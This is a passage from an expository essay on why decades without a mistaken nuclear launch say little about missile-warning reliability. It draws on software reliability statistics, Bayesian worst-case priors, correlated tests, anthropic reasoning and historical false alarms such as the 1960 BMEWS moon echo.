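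Risk analysts can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by studying the sequences of events that could lead to it, as the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Some of those events have happened, so analysts can estimate at least roughly how often they occur. Hellman has applied this method to nuclear war as a whole. He considers 10 percent a year "almost surely too high" for the risk of a full-scale war. At that rate, the world would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding one for 66 years.

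Barrett and his co-authors built such a model for war by mistake between the United States and Russia. In the model, false alarms occur at the rates recorded from 1977 to 1983, some are escalated through successive levels of conference, and a leader then decides whether to fire. The model also includes the chance of a crisis. The most likely value is 2 percent a year, based on the Cuban missile crisis being the only one in fifty years.

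Barrett and colleagues estimate the probability of a step that has never happened by first treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updating on the cases in which the step could have occurred but did not. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). Their data include only six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years. If those were the only cases, the estimated chance that the next one would become a Missile Attack Conference would be 1 in 8. With no cases, it would be 1 in 2, which is just the starting assumption. They use the same method for the leader's decision to launch, for which there are almost no historical cases.

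Barrett and colleagues estimate that the chance of a mistaken launch by either country averages 2 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. At 7 percent a year, the chance of going 66 years without such a launch would be about 1 percent, so the record is evidence against the top of this range. It doesn't show which of the remaining values is right, and they still span more than two orders of magnitude. Barrett and colleagues advise giving less weight to the specific values than to the ranges and trends. Some of their assumptions probably overstate the risk, while the model omits many other ways the system could fail.

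The model also reproduces the cancellation in the alarm counts. Assuming fewer past false alarms lowered the estimated risk, but by less than it lowered the number of alarms. There were then fewer cases in which officers had declined to escalate, so the estimated chance of escalation went up.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers encountered this problem before most others. A critical system on an airliner is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

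In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that it is infeasible to show that software meets such a requirement. By the 3/T rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion hours takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would need 340 years.

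Butler and Finelli also ruled out the obvious alternatives. They found that reliability growth models need too much testing as well. Running several separately written programs together would help greatly if they failed independently, but confirming that independence at such low failure rates would also take an impossibly long test.

Missile warning belongs in the same class. A rate of one mistaken launch in 10,000 years is one in about 88 million hours, which is only about eleven times easier to demonstrate than the aircraft requirement. American warning systems have operated for 66 years, or fewer than 600,000 hours.

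In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken their 1993 paper, and Butler and Finelli's, to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can validate. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can afford to collect, and it changes over time. Cheap computers now let engineers simulate far more hours of operation than they could in 1990. The main doubt then shifts from the number of hours to whether engineers can trust the simulation and the program that marks each result right or wrong.

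Requirements have also become stricter, which makes them harder to validate from operating experience. The same article reports that the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England was allowed to fail no more than once in ten million demands. For a later British reactor design, the limit was once in a billion.

### Starting from a belief

The 3/T rule uses only the number of quiet years, while Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include other knowledge. The assessor begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates. The assessor then raises the probability of rates that made the evidence more likely and lowers the others, which gives the posterior. For missile warning, the table of quiet years shows that this update changes the prior very little. The probability of a 1 in 10,000 rate rises by only about 6 percent relative to that of a 1 in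 1,000 rate, because the quiet years were only slightly more likely under the lower rate.

What happens if the assessor knows almost nothing beforehand? Littlewood and Strigini represent this with a flat prior, which treats all failure rates alike. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours works out as

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the formula gives a probability of one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. After 66 years without a mistaken launch, the formula gives an even chance of another 66 and a 1 in 67 chance of a mistaken launch in the next year. For that yearly chance to fall to 1 in 10,000, the system would have to run for almost 10,000 years without a mistaken launch.

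They admit that this prior is "rather unrealistic". It gives a rate of 1,000 failures an hour the same weight as a rate of one a century, and no engineer believes that. So they asked instead what an assessor would have to believe beforehand for a modest test to be enough.

In their example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a thousand-hour test. One prior that just meets this requirement after the test gives a 46 percent chance before it, so the test raises the assessor's confidence by only four percentage points. With another suitable prior, the starting figure is 49.9 percent. An assessor who believes after the thousand-hour test that the system can run for a million hours more or less believed it beforehand.

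The example also applies to missile warning, because only the ratio of the two times matters. An assessor who concludes from 66 years without a disaster that the system has an even chance of lasting another 66,000 must have been close to that view beforehand. The view may be reasonable, but it has to be justified by something other than those 66 years.

### The least favourable conclusion

Priors are hard to write down honestly. An engineer may be able to defend a statement like "I am 80 percent sure that the rate is below this figure" but have no basis for the exact probability curve that a full Bayesian calculation needs. Whoever draws the curve can make it too optimistic without noticing.

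Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and several colleagues introduced in 2011, addresses this problem by having the assessor state only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then searches all the priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews a version that is easy to calculate by hand.

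Suppose that an assessor is 80 percent sure that mistaken launches happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and has no other opinion. The government wants to know how confident it can be that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000 a year. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80 percent at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the assessor's belief allows. It puts the other 20 percent just above 1 in 1,000, where the system fails the requirement but is still good enough to produce a long clean record. After 66 quiet years, the confidence is

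0.8 × e^(−0.0066) / (0.8 × e^(−0.0066) + 0.2 × e^(−0.066)) ≈ 0.81.

Operating experience has raised the assessor's confidence by one percentage point. Reaching 95 percent would take about 1,700 years without a disaster. Under the 3/T rule, it would take 3,000, so the assessor's belief shortens the wait, but not enough to be useful.

The result is much worse if the assessor can say only that they are 80 percent sure the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which is the requirement itself. The least favourable prior then puts 80 percent of the probability exactly at the limit and 20 percent just above it. Both rates would produce practically the same record, so no number of years without a disaster can raise the confidence above 80 percent. Under this worst-case approach, the assessor can learn from experience only if there is some reason to think the system is much better than required.

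Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much more evidence this caution requires. They considered software that acts only on demand, such as the program that shuts down a reactor, and asked how many demands it must handle without failure before an assessor can make a given claim about the next ones. One claim was a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 correctly. With a prior that spreads belief evenly over all failure probabilities, this claim requires 4,602 demands. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges and assumed the worst within each range. Across this and two similar claims, the requirement rose to between 39,000 and 52,000 demands. So an assessor who uses the even prior merely because it is convenient may be claiming about ten times as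 much as their beliefs about the three ranges support.

In one case under this method, a single failure raises the requirement from about 39,000 demands to about 59,000. If the assessor's beliefs about the best systems are too vague, no amount of success after a failure is enough.

The worst-case prior is used to test whether the evidence excludes an unfavourable possibility. Salako and Muhammad agree that it does not describe anyone's beliefs. No real engineer thinks that a failure rate must be either exactly 1 in 10,000 or slightly over 1 in 1,000. A poor result shows that the evidence is weak, but it does not predict that the system will fail. The weakness of the evidence still matters most to a government deciding whether it may rely on a warning system.

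### When success lowers confidence

All the calculations so far treat each year or test as an independent trial, which is often wrong. If a simulator keeps sending a program easy inputs, or the checking software cannot recognise an error, the first success makes later ones almost certain.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied an assessor who thinks that tests are probably, but not certainly, independent. Their model has two parameters: the probability that the software fails a given test, and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the second probability is 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test. A program with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99 percent chance of a perfect record, whether the record covers ten tests or ten million.

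One example uses a target from Sizewell B, a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Three imaginary assessors started with 60, 63 and 83 percent confidence that the system met this target, and each allowed a 5 percent chance that successive results were positively correlated. As successful tests accumulated, conservative confidence in the target being met rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

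A simplified example shows why. Suppose an assessor considers three possibilities:

- The system is good, with a failure probability of 0.5 in 10,000 and independent tests (60 percent).
- The system is bad, with a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 and independent tests (35 percent).
- The system is equally bad, but the test results are all the same (5 percent).

| Successful tests without a failure | Confidence that the system is good |
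|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 72% |
| 15,000 | 81% |
| 50,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 7% |

At first, each success makes it less likely that the system is bad and the tests are independent, so confidence in the system rises. But even the good system fails sometimes, and it has less than a 1 percent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests in a row. If every test is bound to give the same result as the first, a bad system has a 99.98 percent chance of passing them all. By then, a lack of independence between the tests is a likelier explanation for the clean record than a good system.

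Confidence need not fall if the assessor also gives some probability to the system being perfect, because that possibility predicts the clean record just as well. Moving 10 of the 60 percentage points from "good" to "perfect" makes confidence settle at about 67 percent instead of falling to zero. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in the same direction. A negative correlation, where failures tend to alternate with successes, made no visible difference in their examples. In their companion paper, they found situations in which a record with a few failures inspires more confidence than a perfect one. This makes sense, since an isolated failure shows that the tests can detect a failure and that the results do not all go the same way.

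The 20,784 conferences may not be independent trials. If officers could dismiss nearly all of them with the same quick check, the long list contains little more information than a short one would. The same faulty chip caused the alarms of both 3 and 6 June 1980.

### How much evidence about the design can add

If quiet years prove so little, confidence in the system has to come mostly from knowing how it was built. The simplest evidence of this kind is the builders' past success. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, if we start with no knowledge of the builders' success rate, the expected probability that their next project succeeds after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next project fails.

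Even this calculation is too optimistic, because "success" means that a product actually reached an extremely low failure rate, and nobody has measured that for most products. The calculation also treats the next project as similar to the earlier ones, but engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. When Littlewood and Strigini combined a good development record with a long faultless test, they got more confidence than from either alone, but not dramatically more.

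Their 2011 article makes a more promising suggestion. Careful design, checking and mathematical proof all aim to remove faults altogether, so they are evidence that a program has *no* faults, and only indirectly evidence that its failure rate is below some small number. This matters for long-term predictions because a program with no faults never fails, so confidence that it has none does not decrease as we predict further ahead.

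Salako and Muhammad give a formula for this case. If we apply it to years and assume nothing about the failure rate of a system that has faults, it gives the following worst-case results after 66 quiet years.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Confidence in the next 66 years | Confidence in the next 6,600 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 11% |
| 50% | 83% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 91% |

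This is the best case for combining design evidence with experience, and over a short period it is a good one. An assessor who is 50 percent sure that the system is perfect can be at least 83 percent sure of another 66 quiet years. But over the longer period, the quiet years add almost nothing to the assessor's original belief. A single failure would invalidate the argument by proving that the system was not perfect.

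Proof is a realistic way to become 90 percent sure that a small program has no fault. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini could not name any class of practical software for which proof gave nearly complete assurance, but by 2009 researchers had proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. A proof of this kind could cover the program that checks NORAD's outgoing messages. It would not cover the chips that run the program, and nobody can prove that the officers who read the messages, or the president, are free of faults. A mistaken launch needs errors by people as well as machines.

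### Would anyone be here to see a failure?

Another objection to counting quiet years is that nobody would be alive to count them if a mistaken launch had led to a war that killed everyone. Anyone who looks back will therefore find a record without such a war, however dangerous the system was.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed the general argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), with asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions as their main examples. Suppose that a certain catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening, and that observers survive it one time in ten. In 100 possible histories, the catastrophe happens in 50 and leaves observers in 5 of them. Observers also exist in the 50 histories without it. Only 5 of these 55 histories with observers include a catastrophe, so the observers will tend to think it much rarer than it is. The "shadow" is the part of the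 past that they cannot see. If nobody ever survives the catastrophe, all observers have a clean record, and it seems they can learn nothing from it about the risk.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates from the historical record. A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie shows why one might agree. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, they all fire, and he survives. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss.

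The same reasoning applies to warning systems. Suppose someone in 1960 thinks a system is equally likely to be safe, with a 99 percent chance of 66 years without a mistaken launch, or dangerous, with a 5 percent chance. She can calculate in advance that if she is alive in 2026 and there has been no mistaken launch, the odds will be about 20 to 1 that the system is safe. It would be odd for her to abandon that conclusion in 2026 merely because she had to be alive to draw it. People who accept the anthropic shadow have to say that her survival is not evidence, and much of the dispute is about whether a person's own existence can count as evidence.

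In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall argued from our species' survival for about 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They judged that survivorship bias was unlikely to change this conclusion. They also warned that a long history gives no such assurance about dangers people have created recently.

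For missile warning, the anthropic shadow is at most partial, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and some of them would surely ask how it began. Suppose a mistaken launch would halve the number of people left to ask. Even if the anthropic shadow argument is entirely correct, the 95 percent bound rises only from 4.5 to about 5.6 percent a year. If only a tenth were left, it would rise to about 8 percent. Both increases are small compared with the gap between 4.5 percent and 1 in 10,000, which exists because the record covers only 66 years.

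## Whether peacetime operation resembles a crisis

The bounds from quiet years assume that the system will meet the same mix of conditions in the future as in the past. Engineers call this mix the operational profile, which covers the inputs and conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. A failure rate applies only to the profile under which it was measured, because the same faults can cause failures much more often under another.

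Suppose a warning computer receives two kinds of input. It misreads a routine input once in a million times and an unusual one once in a hundred. In peacetime, one input in 10,000 is unusual, so the overall chance of misreading an input is

0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000002,

or 1 in 500,000. In a crisis, one input in ten is unusual, and the chance becomes

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

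or 1 in 1,000. The computer now fails 500 times as often, although nobody has changed it. An analyst who had only the peacetime total could not have predicted this, because the total does not reveal which inputs caused the failures.

The European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996 while running guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to store. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites the accident as proof that a small change in operational profile can be catastrophic.

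### When an operating record counts

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has an annex on judging existing software by its past use (Part 7, Annex D). It lists how many failure-free hours or demands are needed to support each level of reliability. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, and Bev Littlewood judged the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. It contains less than a basic statistics course, and assessors had told them that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their logs and read off a result. Ladkin and Littlewood set several conditions that a record must meet first.

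The future inputs must have the same distribution as the recorded ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "similar" is not good enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will occasionally fail, even if the inputs are otherwise identical.

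Missile warning does not meet this condition if the future includes a crisis, when even the communication lines would be different. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, describes a 2011 American instruction under which sensors send each report by two routes. The fast route handles everyday work but is not built to survive an attack. The slower route is built to survive one, but the receiving computer discards the slow copy when the fast copy arrives first. Everyday operation therefore provides less evidence about the slower route, which would matter most once warheads had started to land.

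The people keeping the record must also have detected every failure, including any hidden by another failure. False alarms are fairly easy to detect because no missiles arrive. But a fault that would have blocked a real warning can go unnoticed if no attack comes and no test triggers the fault.

Each use must start afresh, with a constant chance of failure. A program that shuts down a reactor can meet this condition if it returns to the same initial state every time. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers an operating system that has run for 100 million hours without a failure in a certain safety function. The function may fail at most once in ten million hours, so the record is more than three times as long as the 3/T rule requires. But an operating system carries information forward, so only a complete run from start-up to shut-down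 can count as a trial. All the inputs during that run form a single input, which will almost certainly never recur. Ladkin concludes that justifying the calculation is close to infeasible, yet the annex recommends it particularly for operating systems.

A warning system also runs continuously, and its response to an alert depends partly on what its operators remember of earlier ones. Officers who had seen the false alarm of 3 June 1980 probably interpreted the one on 6 June differently. Officials in the other country remember earlier events too, and if they react to an alert, the sensors will detect new activity.

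Hidden dependencies can also invalidate a record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developers assured assessors that they had carefully avoided any dependence on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working. An enemy preparing a nuclear attack would have good reason to jam signals and disrupt computers, so a country might discover such dependencies in its warning system only when it most needed the system.

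Daniels and Tudor reject this kind of calculation for most software, however carefully an assessor applies it. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples violate the model's conditions. He is right, but nobody could tell that from the 35,040 hours alone. The disagreement makes little difference for missile warning, because Daniels and Tudor would reject the calculation and Ladkin would require conditions that the system does not meet.

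Decades of peacetime operation are good evidence that the American warning system can cope with sunlight, foreign missile tests and ordinary breakdowns, but they do not establish how often it would fail in a crisis.

### Both sides on alert

Borning thought American and Soviet nuclear forces should be seen as one system, because each side watched and responded to the other. In calm periods, he wrote, this system probably had enough human checks to absorb one error or even several. In a crisis, each side would respond faster and more strongly to the other, and an error on one side would be more likely to cause an alert on both. He compared this to 1914, when the European powers' mobilizations triggered one another.

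The Soviet Union could have observed some of the American precautions during the false alarm of 3 June 1980. The Pentagon said it saw no rise in Soviet readiness in response. But when a reporter asked Assistant Defense Secretary Thomas Ross about the danger of escalating responses, he answered, "I'm going to duck that question," according to Borning. At a later press conference, officials could not give an assurance that another false alert would not start a chain reaction.

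As far as Borning could learn from public sources, the two countries' warning and command systems had never operated while both sides were on high alert. He based his statement that the Missile Attack Conference had never met on Hart and Goldwater's report, which was then more than six years old.

Huessy has testified informally that no such conference has met since. No public evidence shows otherwise, but no official record confirms his account. The name may also be out of date, since the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses refers to National Event and National Threat conferences. Blair (2019) writes in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time "during real-world situations and exercises". This suggests that officials have convened some high-level conference over real events, though Blair does not say that a president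 took part.

High alert on one side has occurred. Russia put its "deterrence forces", which include nuclear weapons, on high alert on 27 February 2022, three days after it invaded Ukraine. Staack, Bläsius and Schwalb (2022) warned at the time, in *The Risk of Accidental Nuclear War and the War in Ukraine*, that getting through a similar alert safely in 2014 did not guarantee that the next would also pass safely. The United States announced no matching step, so even this episode did not provide the test Borning had in mind.

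### How expectation changes an alarm

A crisis would alter the meaning of an alarm even if the sensor worked exactly as it does in peacetime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor raises one false alarm per million hours and never misses an attack. Let *a* be the chance of an attack in a given hour, as judged before the alarm, and *f* the chance of a false alarm in that hour. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

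a / (a + f).

In peacetime an officer might estimate the chance of an attack at one in a billion per hour. The formula gives 0.000000001 / (0.000000001 + 0.000001), or about 0.1 percent. In a severe crisis the same officer might estimate it at one in 100,000 per hour, and the formula gives 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.000001), or about 91 percent.

| Chance of attack per hour | Equivalent over a two-week crisis | Probability that an alarm is real |
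|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 30,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 300 | 91% |

On these numbers, a president who thought there was only a 1 in 300 chance of attack during a two-week crisis should be 91 percent sure that an alarm in those two weeks was real. That confidence is reasonable, because attacks are more likely in a crisis and a president who ignored this would be slower to recognise a real one.

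The answer depends heavily on *a*, which is a guess about an enemy's intentions. Experience with the sensor cannot improve that guess. Two advisers who agree completely about the equipment could reach opposite conclusions about the same alarm if only one of them thinks the enemy leader is bluffing.

The false alarm rate may also rise in a crisis. If it rises tenfold, to one in 100,000 hours, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack falls from 91 percent to 50 percent. Officers who still used the peacetime rate, the only one they had measured, would be far too confident that the attack was real.

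These numbers also affect how much credit the officers of 1979 and 1980 deserve for disbelieving their screens. They had good specific reasons, such as sensors that showed nothing. But almost any alarm at that time was bound to be false, so their expectations led them to the correct answer. In a crisis, officers' expectations might lead them to the wrong one. Staack and colleagues make the same point about the war in Ukraine, arguing that people who consider an attack plausible are more likely to believe an alarm.

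There would be only minutes to resolve the doubt. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2019), time pressure increases the risk of both launching against a nonexistent attack and failing to respond to a real one. Hart and Goldwater found that there was "an air of confusion" in June 1980 even after officers had decided that the data were wrong. Borning expected much worse confusion if officers suspected that the data were right.

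### The night of 5 November 1956

People's expectations also influence which reports they connect. Borning retells an example from Bracken. In early November 1956, Soviet troops were suppressing an uprising in Hungary, while Britain, France and Israel were fighting Egypt over the Suez Canal. On the night of 5 November, the American military headquarters in Europe received word of unidentified jets over Turkey. There were also reports of 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Russian fleet passing through the Dardanelles.

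Together they looked like the start of a Soviet attack. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the events "might trigger off all the NATO operations plan", which then meant a single massive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. But the supposed jets over Turkey were a flock of swans, the fighters over Syria were escorting the country's president, the bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

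On an ordinary night, four different duty officers might have dealt with these reports and forgotten them. A statistician would probably not have counted any of them as a warning system failure. The danger came from their combination, which can't be measured by recording how often each kind of report is mistaken.

Suppose an analyst begins the night thinking that the odds of an imminent attack are 1 in 10,000, then receives four reports, each ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the reports are independent, they raise the odds by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, and the analyst should think an attack as likely as not. But a crisis can produce all four reports without an attack, because observers are nervous, more aircraft are flying, and headquarters asks for reports that it would normally ignore. If the four together are no stronger evidence than one, the odds are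 only about 1 in 1,000. The analyst has to judge which calculation is closer to the truth, and gets little practice at this in peacetime.

Warning systems have since become much faster and more complex. Borning worried about "data fusion", the use of computers to merge reports from many sources into one picture, because officers would have less time to check whether the reports belonged together. Wright makes a related point about the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979. He writes that the situation would have been much more serious if communications had been down or if radars had happened to detect unrelated missile launches.

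### New equipment and old evidence

Even a record that included several crises would lose some value as the equipment changed. Daniels and Tudor hold that when anyone changes a program, the count of failure-free hours must restart from zero, unless the engineers can justify keeping the old data. By that standard, most of the 66 years used earlier do not count as experience with the current system. The United States has replaced the computers and satellites of 1980, and according to Hayes, its upgraded early-warning radars now also supply tracking data for missile defence.

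Starting from zero may be too severe, since a good record with earlier systems is some reason to trust the organisation that built the next one. To calculate how much, Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, supposed that three earlier products from the same family had each handled ten million demands without a failure, and asked how likely a fourth was to do the same. The results below use one of the vaguer sets of starting beliefs they tried.

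| Evidence | Chance that the fourth product handles its next ten million demands without failure |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Perfect records of the three earlier products | 75% |
| The fourth product's own perfect record over ten million demands | 96% |
| Both records | 99% |

Even after the rise from 6 to 75 percent, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the new product will fail where its predecessors did not. With the product's own record, that chance is about 1 in 24. Littlewood and Wright call the contribution of the earlier products modest. They also conjecture that, over very long records, *n* perfect predecessors give the next product a chance of n/(n + 1) of matching them. Reaching 99 percent would then take 99 perfect generations, or about 2,000 years if each generation of warning equipment lasts 20 years.

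This assumes the products are similar, meaning an assessor would have no reason beforehand to expect one to be more reliable than another. New weapons make this assumption harder to defend because they change the task as well as the equipment. Blair thought stealthy Russian cruise missiles, launched from submarines near the American coast, would probably escape detection throughout their flight. Success at detecting the hot exhaust of large ballistic missiles is little evidence that a system could detect these cruise missiles.

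Some old experience remains useful. Large rocket motors still glow in the infrared and clouds still reflect sunlight, so crews can still use what they learned about telling the two apart. But other countries do not gain this experience automatically. The Arms Control Association describes an annual report in which the Pentagon says China is making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would allow it to retaliate before an enemy's first strike explodes. If China adopts that posture, its warning system will have a much shorter record than the American one.

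### Evidence from exercises and real launches

Defenders can fairly object that this understates the operating record. Warning crews routinely detect real missiles, and they rehearse what to do if one is heading toward them.

NORAD has long run its assessment procedure routinely on foreign launches, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes. Some of these launches have been serious tests of the procedure. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the resulting Threat Assessment Conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then the president's flying command post had begun to move. This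 episode is better evidence than another uneventful year, because the sensors detected a real event and people judged it correctly against a deadline.

Iran fired more than a hundred ballistic missiles at Israel in a single attack in April 2024, and again that October. These attacks are the closest American satellites have come to observing a massed attack. They are good evidence that the satellites can distinguish many launches at once, which partly answers the complaint that nobody has tested detection on a large scale.

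Experience of missile warning in a regional war does less to validate warning of a nuclear attack on the United States, because American forces apply different standards to each. According to Hayes, commanders in a regional war accept more false reports in order to get reports as fast as possible, since short-range missiles arrive so quickly. Warning of an attack on the United States must be "unambiguous". A count of false reports from a regional war would therefore probably exaggerate how often the national system raises false alarms, and the speed of those reports might exaggerate how quickly it could confirm an attack. In 2024, moreover, nobody was trying to blind the American satellites, and no American president had ten minutes to decide on nuclear retaliation.

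Exercises can cover some of what real launches leave out, including the conference with the president and the transmission of orders. They have already revealed faults. Blair writes that he personally knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, the successor to the Strategic Air Command, mistakenly retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. This worrying error is a strong argument for holding exercises.

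To yield a failure rate, however, an exercise has to resemble the real thing statistically. Littlewood and Wright, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, define operational testing as the use of test cases with the same statistical properties as those in real use. For a reactor's shutdown software, engineers can work out a reasonable mix of cases from how reactors behave. For a nuclear crisis between two alerted powers, nobody has observed the mix, so whoever writes the exercise has to guess it. (Simulations have the same problem.)

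More realistic exercises can also be dangerous, because the other side may not know that they are exercises. In November 1983, when relations with Moscow were very bad, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Marshal Akhromeyev, a Soviet chief of staff, called Europe-wide NATO exercises "the most dangerous" in an interview published by the National Security Archive. Historians still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were. But The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret American review of 1990 concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". To best answer Borning, an exercise would have to put both countries' forces on high alert together, and each country would have to trust that the other was only practising.

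## Events the designers did not foresee

Tests and exercises can include only events that someone has thought of. In October 1960, a new American radar network raised an alarm in its first week of operation because of something its designers had not accounted for.

### The moon over Greenland

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a chain of radars facing the Soviet Union across the Arctic. Ray summarises the original requirement in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history. The network was to aspire to "100 per cent reliability" and to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects, though his summary does not mention the moon.

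The first station, at Thule in Greenland, started work around 1 October 1960. Its four antennas sent out two fans of radar pulses, one above the other. A missile climbing from the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would calculate its path and landing point. On 5 October the moon rose through the lower fan and, about 20 minutes later, through the upper one. The alarm at NORAD went to level five, which was the highest level at the time.

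A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. The Thule antennas could detect missiles up to about 2,500 nautical miles away, and an echo from that distance takes about 0.03 seconds to return. An echo from the moon takes 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, so it could treat the moon's echo as the echo of a recent pulse. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the engineer who ran the project, says the moon's echoes looked exactly like those from much nearer missiles.

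Engineers knew that the moon reflects radar, but few had worked with a radar powerful enough for this to matter. *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* (1961), by the Pentagon's research directorate (ODDR&E), reports that a lunar echo had seemed remarkable a few years earlier. By 1961 such echoes were a nuisance that engineers had to screen out.

Many accounts add that the warning system reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Borning gives this figure, and Wright (2015) repeats it in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, though he warns that sources disagree about what happened next. Two official histories don't mention a percentage. Ray writes that the computer predicted no impacts, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues agree in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department,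 and add that the Strategic Air Command also treated the alarm as false.

The top-level alarm is well documented, but the percentage is not. It may have begun as someone's explanation of what level five meant. Even if the computer did produce the figure, it could only have compared an attack with the other explanations in its program, which did not include the moon.

The more dramatic versions of the story also deserve caution. Time describes "a frantic flap" across the continent. In Radomes' *BMEWS*, a former Thule technician recalls thousands of threat warnings and the doors of Cheyenne Mountain closing for hours. According to Ray, however, NORAD's operations centre was then in a three-storey building at an air base. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper article from about a year after the event, reports a false signal of only one missile.

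Engineers soon found a way to keep lunar echoes out of the computer. False alarms then came from vehicles driving near the antennas, from signal generators that technicians used for maintenance, and from satellites and their fragments. By July 1961 engineers had dealt with all of these. This was rapid reliability growth, and Borning accepts that routine operation quickly exposes problems like the moon, which rises so regularly that the radar was bound to detect it soon.

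### A failure that took years to appear

The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, had run for several years when a single hardware fault brought down the whole network in October 1980. Its designers had meant to make such a failure impossible. Eric Rosen (1981) explained how it happened in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*.

Each machine on the network regularly sent the others a status message, numbered from 0 to 63, so that they could keep the newest and discard the rest. After 63 the numbers started again at 0, so the machines treated them as a circle. A number counted as newer than another if it was less than half the circle ahead. If the two were exactly half the circle apart, the larger counted as newer. This worked as long as the messages in circulation had neighbouring numbers, which they always did.

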